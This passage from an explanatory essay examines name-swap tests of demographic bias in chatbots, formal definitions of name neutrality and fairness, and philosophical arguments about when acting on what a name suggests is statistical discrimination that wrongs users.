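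This difference affected how often people read the names as Black. Respondents identified names typical of the least educated Black mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, but names typical of the most educated only 59.5% of the time. The names that signal race most clearly therefore also tend to signal low social class. If a chatbot gives worse advice to DaQuan than to Jake, we can't tell from the test whether the model responded to race or class. Adding a surname such as Washington, as Salinas and colleagues did in their study of used-car offers, makes the racial signal clearer but doesn't remove the class signal.

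It is less clear whether this confusion matters in practice. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names on the résumés. Language models may differ from employers, so researchers would have to test them separately.

Swapping names to change a user's apparent race can also change their apparent religion or age. The white names that Tonneau's group took from Rosenman's data include Yitzchok and Rivky, which are mostly Orthodox Jewish names, and the Black names include Mamadou and Fatou, which are common among West African Muslims. The Black women's names from Tzioumis include Hattie and Mamie, which were fashionable in the United States around 1900.

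Names carry different associations outside the United States. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, note that many South Indian names indicate caste, and that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. They also distinguish between how well a name reveals a person's identity and how well it predicts what others will take that identity to be. Names can be better evidence of perceived identity, which is what a name-swap test needs, since the model responds only to the text it is given. But the researcher still has to check that the model associates the name with the intended identity.

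Another problem with choosing names with strong associations is that most people don't have one. In Gaddis's records, only 18.9% of Black children had a name more common among Black mothers than among white mothers. The names Black mothers chose most often included Anthony and Ashley, so the two users in the "ece" example could easily both be Black. A test with names like Lakisha and Jamal covers a minority of Black users. Many of the others have names that give the model little reason to guess any race.

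Non-binary users are even harder to represent with a name, so a name-swap test can miss differences in how models treat them. Weeber and colleagues tried names that both men and women use, and found no significant differences between the answers these users and the others received. But when other cues, especially explicit statements, identified a user as non-binary, the answers differed significantly from those given to men or women in six of the eight kinds of task. For example, the models gave non-binary users more liberal answers to political questions and advised them more often to seek medical care.

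### Can a test change only someone's race?

Better lists of names would solve some of these problems. But several social scientists and philosophers have raised the more basic objection that it may make no sense to change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same.

A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, therefore study perceived traits rather than actual ones. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, instead propose treating race as a collection of separate elements, some of which researchers can vary. On that view, a name-swap test measures the effect of only one element. The 2026 results fit this view well, since name, dialect and explicit label had different effects on the same models.

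In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that trying to isolate the effect of race is a mistake. She understands race as a social status that slavery, segregation and other institutions created, and thinks this status changes the meaning of everything else about a person. Suppose two résumés list the same high-school diploma. Because many American cities have long neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's diploma represents a worse education. To the employer, the two applicants then differ in education as well as race, even though their credentials are identical on paper.

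Kohler-Hausmann still calls experiments with matched applicants "important and valuable". In her view, they reveal discrimination because most of us already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, and the experiment shows that they don't receive it. Much of the support for a finding of discrimination therefore comes from this moral judgement, though researchers attribute it to the experimental design.

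Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply this argument to class. They cite studies in which Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. How a researcher should treat those beliefs depends on whether they are part of perceiving someone as Black. If they are, choosing middle-class Black names removes some of the effect she wanted to measure. If they are something separate, she should hold them constant, because ignoring class would exaggerate the effect of race.

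The data can't answer this question, because the answer depends on what race is and what equal treatment requires. The two philosophers want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about both, not to abandon empirical tests. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) offers principles for stating the assumptions behind "what if" questions about social categories. Tonneau's group state and defend the assumptions behind their own tests when they explain why they think the right answers should not depend on race.

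Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the name swap as a test of racial discrimination. He argues that it changes a signal of race rather than race itself:

race → name → outcome

The researcher changes the name to one the person would plausibly have had if they had belonged to the other group, and observes the outcome. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. A researcher can offer an original as if it were a forgery and see what buyers will pay, without having to turn it into a forgery. The test works even though the value of authenticity, like race, is a product of social convention.

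He accepts that the method works only when researchers can isolate the signal. In one experiment, actors re-enacted a 2016 presidential debate with the candidates' genders reversed but the same words and gestures. Some of the audience disliked how much the male "Clinton" smiled. People judge a smile differently in a man and a woman, so a fairer version might have changed the smiling too, and then other gestures, with no obvious place to stop. A résumé avoids most of this problem because the employer sees only a page of text. A single typed request is like a résumé, but a long conversation is closer to the debate because it also reveals the user's dialect and interests.

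Weinberger also concedes that swapping a signal can't separate race from class. His defence assumes that whoever receives the signal understands it, which is doubtful for language models. When GPT-5.2 gives Black and white names the same legal advice, it may be treating the two groups alike, or it may not have connected the names with race. A null result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat a user whose race it had recognised.

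These objections don't affect the narrower claim that a name-swap test measures the effect of names. Anyone can replace "Tyrone" with "Greg" and leave every other word of a request unchanged. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends suspending judgement on whether race is a cause, but a reader who accepts this can still agree that the name is a cause.

Swapping names isolates the effect of a name better with a language model than with an employer. An employer responds to a given application only once, so the researcher never sees how the same person would have responded to the other name. A model can answer the same request under both names, starting afresh each time, so any difference beyond chance comes from the name, whatever the model associates with it. That is enough to show whether someone would have received different advice under another name.

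A test of how race affects a model's responses has to vary more than the name. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users give, checking what each one conveys to the model, and reporting a separate result for each. A single average could show no difference between Black and white users because the dialect and label results cancelled out.

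## What could it mean to treat a name as neutral?

A chatbot can treat names as neutral in at least seven senses. The strictest requires the same words for every user, and the loosest allows any difference that the request justifies. A model can meet some of these standards and fail others, so the claim that a chatbot ignores names means little without a specified standard.

### The same words or the same chances

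Under the strictest standard, a request always gets the same answer, word for word, whoever sends it. Ordinary chatbots fail this standard even if names have no effect, because sampling makes their answers vary. A developer could meet it by making the software always choose the most probable token, provided that the name never changes which token is most probable.

Name invariance requires identical probabilities instead of identical words. If x is the request, y an answer, and n and n′ any two names, then

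p(y | x, n) = p(y | x, n′) for every x, y, n and n′

Two users can still get different answers, but only by chance. A model that always gives the same answer automatically has name invariance, because that answer has probability 1 under every name.

Name invariance still allows a model to answer differently with a name than without one, as long as every name has the same effect. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a stricter definition, fairness through unawareness, which requires the output to be the same as it would be without information about the user's group. For names, this means p(y | x, n) = p(y | x). The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested come closer to name invariance than to unawareness, because "Tyrone" and "Greg" changed their answers in nearly the same way.

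Taken literally, name invariance forbids a chatbot to write "Dear Ashley", although Eloundou and colleagues consider it reasonable to use a stored name in a greeting or a form. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, avoid this problem by comparing only the parts of an answer that matter:

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

Here x and x′ are two versions of a prompt that differ only in a demographic description, such as "female" or "male". H(Y) stands for the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. This definition allows the greeting to vary but not the advice. But H has no general form for open-ended text, as the researchers acknowledge. Whether two answers give the same advice in the same tone is therefore a matter of judgment, and large tests usually use another language model to make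 it.

### How far apart the answers are

Exact equality is hard to achieve and harder to verify, so a more practical standard allows a small distance between the two sets of probabilities. A common measure is the total variation distance:

D(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all answers y, of |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose a chatbot gives only two kinds of answer to a request. It gives the first kind with probability 0.5 to Ashley and 0.1 to Anthony, so it gives the second with probability 0.5 to Ashley and 0.9 to Anthony. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The distance on the "ece" request was 0.43. A distance of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and a distance of 1 means the two users never get the same answer.

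The total variation distance is also the most that switching between the two names can change the probability of any outcome, such as the answer proposing engineering projects. It also limits how well someone can guess the name from an answer. If the distance is 0.4, someone who sees one answer, and knows only that it was equally likely to have gone to Ashley or Anthony, can guess the right name at most 70% of the time.

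Near-invariance requires this distance to stay below some tolerance, usually written ε, for every request and every pair of names. A tolerance that looks strict can still allow serious differences in rare outcomes. Suppose a chatbot insults users with one name 1% of the time and users with another name 0.01% of the time. If it otherwise treats them alike, the distance is only 0.0099, even though the chatbot is 100 times as likely to insult users with the first name.

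In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) therefore also consider a measure based on ratios, the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability differs. In the example, that is log 100, or about 4.6. A tight limit on the ratio guarantees a small total variation distance, but the reverse is false. The ratio measure comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any one person in the data.

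Small differences in token probabilities can also accumulate over a long answer, because the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a name makes each of an answer's 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times as likely (1.01^500). A developer who finds that a name changes each token's probability only slightly hasn't shown that it has little effect on whole answers.

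### Averages, quality and stereotypes

A looser standard compares groups of names instead of individual names. For example, it might require a model to give a certain kind of answer equally often, on average across many requests, to users with women's names and users with men's names. Any name-invariant model meets this standard, but a model can meet it without being name-invariant. The table shows a made-up chatbot's probability of advising a user to see a doctor.

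| Request | Women's names | Men's names | Total variation distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About back pain | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| About chest pain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

The averages are equal, yet a woman with chest pain is five times less likely than a man to be told to see a doctor. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that averages can also be equal despite strong discrimination against half of the individuals and equally strong favouritism toward the other half.

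One remedy is to measure the difference on each request before averaging. If the measure can't be negative, differences in opposite directions no longer cancel. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) defines fairness in roughly this way. For each topic, it compares two lists of answers, one for each group, and requires the expected difference to stay below a tolerance.

Another standard is equal quality, which means answers get the same average score whatever the name. It permits different content, so excellent preschool projects for Ashley and excellent circuit projects for Anthony would pass. It also requires a neutral scorer. Demir and colleagues tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training, by giving it identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic description. It scored the answer higher under the "white" prompt than under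 the "black" one in 69% of comparisons, and higher under the "male" prompt than under the "female" one in 74%. A quality gap measured with such a scorer could come from the scorer alone. The researchers reduce this problem by scoring both groups' answers under the same prompt.

The remaining standard that concerns only results is a net harmful-stereotype rate of zero, which means that harmful stereotypes are as frequent as their reversals. Name invariance implies this, because any stereotypes then arise by chance and their reversals are equally likely. Near-invariance keeps the net rate low, because on any one request the rate can't exceed twice the total variation distance between the response distributions for the two names.

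A stereotype rate of zero does not imply name invariance. If Ashley always gets battery-powered circuits and Anthony always gets solar-powered ones, the distance between their answers is 1, but a judge would find no stereotype. OpenAI's low rates are therefore evidence only about stereotypes, and the models' answers could depend on names in many other ways.

Equal quality and a zero stereotype rate don't imply each other either. The preschool and circuit projects could be equally good and still fit a stereotype. A chatbot could also give one group careless answers that no judge would call stereotyped.

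### A default answer that suits one group

All of these standards compare answers with one another without measuring whether the user got what they wanted. Suppose a chatbot always takes "ece" to mean engineering. Suppose also, for illustration, that 80% of the women who send this request work with small children, and 20% of the men do. The chatbot then misreads the request for 80% of the women and 20% of the men. It still meets every standard so far, including equal quality if the scorer sees only the request and the answer.

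Dwork and colleagues describe a similar failure in recruitment. In their example, one group steers its most talented students toward science and engineering, while everyone else steers theirs toward finance. An employer that recruits everyone from economics because it ignores group membership will get the strongest candidates from the majority but weaker ones from the minority, even if it hires from both in proportion.

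People who want identical treatment often assume that a neutral answer exists. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked 491 people in the United States about automatic replies to messages, varying names, dialect and other signs of the sender's identity. Some participants wanted the same "grammatically correct" replies for everyone. The researchers note that "correct" in the United States may mean General American English, a norm promoted mostly from white perspectives. Replies in that variety resemble some users' writing more than others'.

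In the part of the study about names, 39.3% of participants thought that a system should never infer gender from a name, while others preferred replies that did. Even without a name, a model may assume a particular kind of user, since two of the models in Tonneau's study classified nearly all unmarked users as white.

A chatbot that never replies also passes every test for differences in how it treats users with different names. Demir and colleagues describe a less extreme, real case: their own model, before its reward training, was both invariant and unhelpful.

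A standard of neutrality therefore needs a separate requirement that the answers be useful. For "ece", a chatbot can be both neutral and useful by asking which field the user means or by suggesting projects for each. It then doesn't need the name, and neither group gets a default meant for the other.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues propose a more general rule, that a system should treat similar people similarly. They imagine a system M that assigns each person a set of probabilities over outcomes, and they require that

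D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b) for every two people a and b

Here d(a, b) measures how different the two people are for the task, and D measures how differently the system treats them. If d(a, b) is 0.1 and D is the total variation distance, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most ten percentage points between the two people.

Several of the standards above are special cases of this rule. Name invariance sets d to 0 for every pair of users who send the same request and differ only in name, and near-invariance sets it to ε. Setting d to 0.4 for Ashley and Anthony would allow the chatbot in the earlier example to give one kind of answer with probability 0.5 to her and 0.1 to him. The formula doesn't determine whether that is fair, because the measure of similarity is an input to it.

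Dwork and colleagues want that measure to be public and open to continual revision. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and do not want to leave it to the company that uses the system. Lenders already use credit scores in a somewhat similar way. Ideally the measure would show who is truly similar, but they accept that in practice it will be society's best approximation.

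Nobody has such a measure for a general-purpose chatbot, and it is hard to see who could write one. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that writing an appropriate measure could be completely infeasible for a very large set of individuals. A chatbot would also need one for each kind of request, since two users who are alike for a tax question may differ for a question about medication. Dwork and colleagues mention letting users choose from a menu of measures, each protecting certain attributes, but leave open whether applying different measures to different people makes sense.

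The rule also can't guarantee good treatment. Giving everyone the same outcome always satisfies it, so Dwork and colleagues choose the system with the lowest expected loss among those that obey the rule. *What's fair about individual fairness* also objects that a system could make people systematically worse off for no good reason and still treat similar people similarly. A chatbot that was equally rude to everyone would be an example.

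### If the user had belonged to another group

Kusner and colleagues start from a different question: would the same person have got the same result if they had belonged to another group? They call a system counterfactually fair if

P(result is y, had the group been a | what we know) = P(result is y, had the group been a′ | what we know)

for every result y and every alternative group a′. "What we know" includes the person's actual group, a, and everything else the system has observed about them.

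"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group buy red cars more often than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge this group, even though its formula does not include race.

To apply the definition, an analyst first estimates hidden factors, such as the driver's aggressiveness, from the available information. The analyst then changes the driver's group in a causal model while keeping the hidden factors fixed, works out what else would change, including the colour of the car, and calculates the new price.

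Ignoring group membership can make the result less fair. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if they belong to the group. If two drivers each have an aggressiveness of 2 and only the first belongs to the group, they score 3 and 2, and an insurer that looks only at the scores charges the first driver more. An insurer that also knows who belongs to the group can subtract the extra point and charge both the same.

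A chatbot that ignores the user's name has much the same problem, because the name is only one of several routes from group to answer:

group → name → answer

group → dialect → answer

group → topic → answer

Ignoring the name closes only the first route. This is how OLMo 2's salary figures could differ by dialect but hardly by name. Dwork and colleagues call the remaining signals redundant encodings. They observe that deleting the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide someone's sexual orientation, because the person's friendships can reveal it. Months of stored chatbot conversations may reveal as much. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that unstructured training data make fairness through unawareness impossible for language models.

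Counterfactual fairness is also very hard to achieve. The simplest method is to use only information that group membership does not influence. A chatbot has almost no such information, since a user's group can influence both what they ask and how they phrase it. A pregnant woman probably wouldn't have asked which medicines are safe in pregnancy if she had been a man, but a chatbot can't answer her question while ignoring its topic.

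Kusner and colleagues mention versions of their definition that treat only some causal routes as unfair. For a chatbot, one might let the topic, but not the name, affect the answer, and let dialect affect the tone but not the salary figure. Someone has to choose which routes to allow, and data alone can't confirm the causal model behind those choices because, as the researchers acknowledge, many models can fit the same observations, even when those observations include experiments.

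### Deciding when the name is relevant

The loosest standard allows a name to change an answer only where the name is relevant to the request. If R is the set of requests for which a name is relevant, then

p(y | x, n) = p(y | x, n′) for every request x outside R

How strict this standard is depends on which requests someone puts in R. If R is empty, the standard is the same as name invariance, and if R contains every request, it rules out nothing.

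A name-invariant model always meets this standard, because the standard permits differences without requiring any. Wang, Phan and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that a fair system must sometimes differentiate between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike. Their own multiple-choice questions name two groups and offer three answers: one group, the other group, or no difference. Half of the questions warrant a distinction between the groups.

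They score models in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers to the questions that warrant a distinction. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on this measure. Contextual awareness checks that the model doesn't also draw distinctions where it shouldn't:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

A model that always picks one of the groups, and picks the right one whenever a distinction is warranted, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A chatbot that adapts to names needs a similar pair of tests, because a model could score well on either one alone by following a single rule for every request.

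Making the judgement a separate step seems to help. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models first decide whether a question warranted different treatment and then answer it. They tested this method against others, including asking the model to reconsider its answer, on four of Wang's sets of questions. It produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. Difference awareness on its own, however, could also rise because a model draws more distinctions everywhere. The researchers also found that correcting the first decision did not always improve the final answer, so a model can judge relevance correctly and still apply that judgement badly.

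People who train or test a model have to decide in advance which requests belong in R. Tonneau and colleagues did this by writing salary questions that included every legitimate reason for a difference in pay. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, following a policy they had developed with experts. They labelled 67% of the pairs as needing the same answer and 15% as needing different ones. For the other 18%, such as advice before a blind date, they accepted either. Their prompts state the person's race or gender. A chatbot given only a name would have to guess these, and the guess may be too unreliable to use.

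Demir and colleagues call the judgements behind these labels contestable. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not their scoring rules or how they divided the data, because they do not want to present their view of when demographics matter as the truth.

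## Is it wrong to act on what a name suggests?

If a chatbot offers Ashley preschool projects because Ashley is probably a woman, and women more often work with small children, it is engaging in statistical discrimination. This means treating people according to what is generally true of a group they belong to. Most people accept some of it, such as higher car insurance premiums for young drivers, although the term can sound like it describes something wrong by definition. According to *Statistical Discrimination* (Starr, 2023), the US Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected group statistics as a defence of otherwise illegal discrimination, yet such practices are still widespread. Philosophers disagree about when statistical discrimination is wrong and why. Most of their objections, when applied to chatbots, count against only some uses of a name.

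### The case for using the name

Eloundou and colleagues mention that, in some contexts, one can defend adapting answers to a user's likely group because doing so maximises the expected benefit to the user. They do not develop the argument, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose a chatbot gets the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" equally often from users named Ashley and users named Anthony. Sixty percent of the Ashleys and 20% of the Anthonys want preschool projects, and everyone else wants engineering projects. If the chatbot ignores the name and has to pick one field, its best choice is engineering, which is right for 60% of users. If it uses the name, it can offer preschool projects to Ashley and engineering projects to Anthony, which is right for 70%. Using the name eliminates a quarter of the wrong answers, even though the name is weak evidence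 of what an Ashley wants.

The same reasoning works for any request and any set of names:

average, over names, of the expected value of the best answer for that name ≥ expected value of the best single answer for everyone

The left side can never be smaller, because someone who knows the name can still give the answer they would have given without it. The argument assumes that the probabilities are correct and that the values include everything that matters, such as insult as well as usefulness. Many objections to using names challenge one of these assumptions.

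When Eloundou and colleagues tested ChatGPT, it gave preschool projects to Ashley 48% of the time and to Anthony 5% of the time, instead of always picking the likelier field for each name. With the invented proportions, that mixture would be right for about 63% of users, losing most of the possible benefit. So a defence of the best possible use of names doesn't justify how chatbots actually use them.

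Refusing to use statistics about groups can lead to serious mistakes. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, takes an example from a CIA handbook. A pilot reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter plane. He identifies planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 fighters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones, but he would also call 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones Cambodian. The chance that he is right is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Most people put it well above 50% because they overlook how common each kind of plane is (the base rate). Someone who refuses on principle to consider how common each kind of user is will make the same mistake.

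### What a wrong guess costs

A chatbot does not have to pick one field, because it can suggest projects for both. Suppose that this cautious answer scores 0. A correct guess gains 1 point, because the user gets five useful projects instead of two or three, and a wrong guess loses c points. If the guess is right with probability p, it is worth making only when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × c, or c < p / (1 − p)

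For Ashley, p is 0.6, so guessing stops being worthwhile once a wrong guess loses more than 1.5 times what a correct guess gains. For Anthony, p is 0.8, and the limit is 4 times. The table shows the average score per user for three policies.

| Cost of a wrong guess | Follow the name | Assume engineering for everyone | Offer both fields to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
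| 2 points | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 points | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

Following the name always beats assuming engineering for everyone. But when a mistake costs 3 points, it is worse than offering both fields.

The gain from guessing also depends on how good the cautious answer is. Suppose suggesting projects for both fields is almost as useful as a correct guess, so that guessing correctly gains only 0.2 points while guessing wrong loses 1. The chatbot then needs to be more than 83% sure for a guess to be worthwhile. Since it can write two short lists in a few seconds, it will seldom gain much by guessing.

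When a mistake costs 2 points, the best policy is to guess engineering for Anthony and offer both fields to Ashley, which scores 0.2 on average. But an Anthony who teaches preschool gets nothing useful, while an Ashley with the same job gets two or three good projects. The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, and users who are unusual for their name bear most of the losses.

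### Treating people as individuals

Ashley might complain that she is a particular person, not the average of all Ashleys. Taken literally, this complaint would rule out nearly every inference people make about each other. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss someone who hears one person call another "sweetie" and concludes that they are a couple. This inference works only because people who call each other "sweetie" are usually couples, even though the evidence seems to be about these two people in particular. Similarly, if a chatbot suggests engineering projects because Ashley's request contains the word "breadboard" (a board for building trial circuits), it is relying on a generalisation about people who use that word.

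For the political philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen, treating people as individuals means using the right kind and amount of evidence about them. Suppose that engineers mention breadboards 20 times as often as preschool teachers do. Once Ashley mentions them, the probability that she wants preschool projects falls from 60% to about 7%. For Anthony, it falls to about 1%. Engineering is now the best guess for both, so the name no longer matters. On this interpretation, a chatbot goes wrong when it relies on the name although it has better evidence or could easily get some by asking.

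Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also denies that treating people as individuals means avoiding generalisations. He thinks it requires respecting a morally important property that all persons have, and he draws on work on autonomy, the capacity to direct one's own life. Ashley used that capacity when she chose her field. If she mentioned her engineering course earlier in the chat and still gets preschool projects, the chatbot has given a fact about other women more weight than her own decision. If she has not mentioned her field, a guess that she can easily correct does not override any decision she has expressed.

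Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for the personhood of the people it disadvantages. It is doubtful that a language model has any attitudes, so the disrespect may have to be the developer's. A company that knows its chatbot regularly misreads engineers named Ashley and doesn't bother to make it ask could show disrespect through its indifference.

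Lippert-Rasmussen, unlike Eidelson, thinks that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong chiefly because of its harmful effects. If Lippert-Rasmussen is right, we can accept the expected-value argument as long as we count all the harms. On Eidelson's view, some uses of a name could be wrong even though they do more good than harm.

### Treatment that demeans

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. In her view, whether a distinction demeans people depends on its social meaning, given the history and status of their group, rather than on anyone's intentions. A distinction can therefore be wrong even if it rests on an accurate generalisation.

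On this view, a chatbot that explained things more simply to women would demean them by treating them as less able to understand. The 2024 OpenAI study found only a very slight difference in this direction. Giving Ashley battery-powered circuits and Anthony solar-powered ones would not demean either, since neither project suggests that its builder is inferior.

It is harder to say whether preschool projects demean Ashley. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (Babic and Johnson King, 2019) argues that if we are reluctant to assume that a woman is an administrative assistant, we reinforce the idea that there is something bad about being one. A preschool teacher named Ashley could likewise object to the suggestion that preschool projects are an insult. A better complaint is that a chatbot that assumes women are teachers and men are engineers repeats an expectation that has helped keep women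 out of better-paid work. Offering both fields to everyone avoids this without implying that either job is beneath anyone.

Hellman's objection applies to some uses of a name that are accurate and harmless, but not to all uses. It is hard to apply to chatbots because social meaning normally depends on what people can observe, and a user sees only her own answer. One could reply that a policy of talking down to women is demeaning even if each woman believes everyone gets the same explanation. This reply seems plausible for a deliberate policy, but less so for a slight tendency that nobody chose and that only a large statistical test can detect.

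### Can a guess wrong someone by itself?

Hellman and Eidelson focus on how we treat people. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu argues that we can also wrong people by what we believe about them, even when the evidence supports the belief. She imagines a waiter, Spencer, who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that the Black diner at his table will tip badly. Basu grants, for the sake of argument, that Spencer reasons correctly and bears no ill will, but she still thinks he wrongs the diner.

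Basu argues that Spencer's belief can wrong the diner even if it doesn't affect how Spencer treats them. In a similar case, Jake, a security guard, believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. Jake despises his employer, so he does nothing, and he behaves exactly as he would if he thought the purse was hers. Basu thinks he has still wronged Jada, because we care about what people think of us as well as what they do to us.

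Other philosophers have extended this idea to flattering beliefs. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief can wrong someone whether it is true or false, negative or positive. If so, a chatbot might wrong Anthony by assuming he is an engineer, even if he is one and enjoys the projects.

Enoch and Spectre reject this approach in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. They discuss a man who has stopped drinking and comes home from a party smelling of wine because a colleague spilled some on his sleeve. His partner believes that he is drinking again, and he is hurt. Enoch and Spectre point out that he would also be hurt if his partner's confidence that he was drinking merely rose from 10% to 80%. His complaint is the same in both cases, so a good theory should explain both. But the smell of wine is evidence of drinking, and it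 is hard to see how his partner could be at fault for becoming more confident in response to it.

A defender of Basu could say that morality sometimes requires us to disregard the evidence. Enoch and Spectre answer that the partner would then have to think something like "my evidence shows that he is drinking, but I believe that he isn't", which is barely coherent. They suggest that any wrong the partner does is an act or omission connected with the belief, such as failing to ask for an explanation.

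Their point about confidence matters especially for chatbots, because language models work with probabilities throughout and have no obvious moment at which they start to believe something. If raising a probability can wrong a user, a model that has learned how names and jobs are related may wrong Ashley whenever it reads her name, even when it gives her and Anthony the same answer. Few people would accept that conclusion. A more plausible objection is to what the chatbot does with the probability, or to its failure to ask a question. But if Basu's view does apply to language models, it comes closest to condemning every use of a name.

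### How much evidence is enough?

A more moderate view, which philosophers call moral encroachment, is that a belief needs stronger evidence when a mistake would wrong somebody. In *Radical moral encroachment*, Basu (2019) defends a version in which the evidence needed to justify a belief depends on the moral stakes.

Much of the debate concerns an incident in 1995 that Gendler describes. The night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black, so the base rates supported her guess. But he told her that all the attendants were in uniform, and he was not.

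Gendler considers whether the woman's guess might have been rational even though it was insulting. She concludes that a racially divided society seems to force people to choose between being rational and being fair. They can either learn the statistics and acquire associations that they then have to suppress, or remain ignorant of facts about their own society.

Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, thinks that the woman also made a mistake in reasoning. Bolinger distinguishes between finding a claim probable and accepting it. Accepting a claim means no longer taking seriously the possibility that it is false. Before we accept a claim because it is probable, we need to check whether the best option given our evidence would still be best if the claim were certain. If it would not, we should not accept the claim on that basis.

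The "ece" example shows how this works when a mistake loses 2 points. If Ashley is 60% likely to want preschool projects, the best answer covers both fields, but if she were certain to want them, it would contain only preschool projects. The chatbot should therefore not accept that she is a preschool teacher. For Anthony, engineering is the best answer whether he is 80% or 100% likely to want it, so the chatbot can accept that guess for this request.

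But Bolinger also counts later decisions that depend on the same guess, because someone who has accepted a claim stops watching for evidence against it. Suppose the chatbot stores "user is an engineer" in Memory, and a mistake in a later chat would lose 5 points. A probability of 80% is then too low to justify storing the guess. So it can be reasonable to act once on a guess even when it would be unreasonable to store it as a fact.

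Bolinger also thinks that even when statistics make a conclusion highly probable, we are often not entitled to ignore the possibility of error. Suppose 500 people attend an event and only 25 of them pay to get in. There is a 95% chance that Alfred, who attended, did not pay, yet it seems wrong to fine him on this evidence alone. Relying on demographic generalisations is worse, because the same mistakes fall disproportionately on members of the same group.

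Moss takes a related view. As Babic and Johnson King summarise it, the fault is forming a belief without ruling out a salient alternative, and the standard for ruling it out is higher when the case is morally charged. Moss also argues that partial beliefs, like full ones, can count as knowledge. This makes her approach easier to apply to a language model, since a thought such as "Ashley probably teaches preschool" may also fall short of knowledge.

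High stakes do not always favour caution. Babic and Johnson King give the example of a weather forecaster judging whether a tornado is nearby. A false alarm is inconvenient, but missing a tornado would be disastrous, so she should worry more about being too doubtful than about being too confident. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* argues that high moral stakes also make belief in some racial generalisations easier to justify. A blanket rule against acting on weak demographic evidence would not account for such cases.

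### Knowing a statistic without acting on it

Babic and Johnson King argue that Gendler's conflict between rationality and fairness is usually an illusion. In their example, we read a study of 500 women who work at universities, 30% of them faculty and 70% administrative assistants. We then meet Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. It seems we should be 30% confident that she will join the faculty.

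Babic and Johnson King reply that a rational person's confidence depends on her starting point as well as the data. Suppose she starts out as if she had already met 300 women on university faculties and 100 women who were administrative assistants. The study brings her totals to 450 and 450, so she is 50% confident that Mary is faculty. Someone who starts with a weak, even-handed view ends up 31% confident. Babic and Johnson King consider both people rational. The first thinks it worse to mistake a professor for an assistant than the reverse, and her starting point reflects this.

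Babic and Johnson King accept that enough evidence will eventually overcome this reluctance. If the study had covered 5,000 women and found the same proportions, the reluctant person would be 33% confident (1,800 out of 5,400). A language model has learned from far more text than any newspaper article contains, so a charitable starting point would have little effect on associations that are common in its training data. Their solution therefore suits someone with limited evidence better than it suits a chatbot.

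A simpler solution is to estimate the probability accurately and then consider how bad each mistake would be when choosing the answer, as the expected-value calculation does. A chatbot can then estimate a 60% chance that Ashley wants preschool projects and still suggest projects for both fields.

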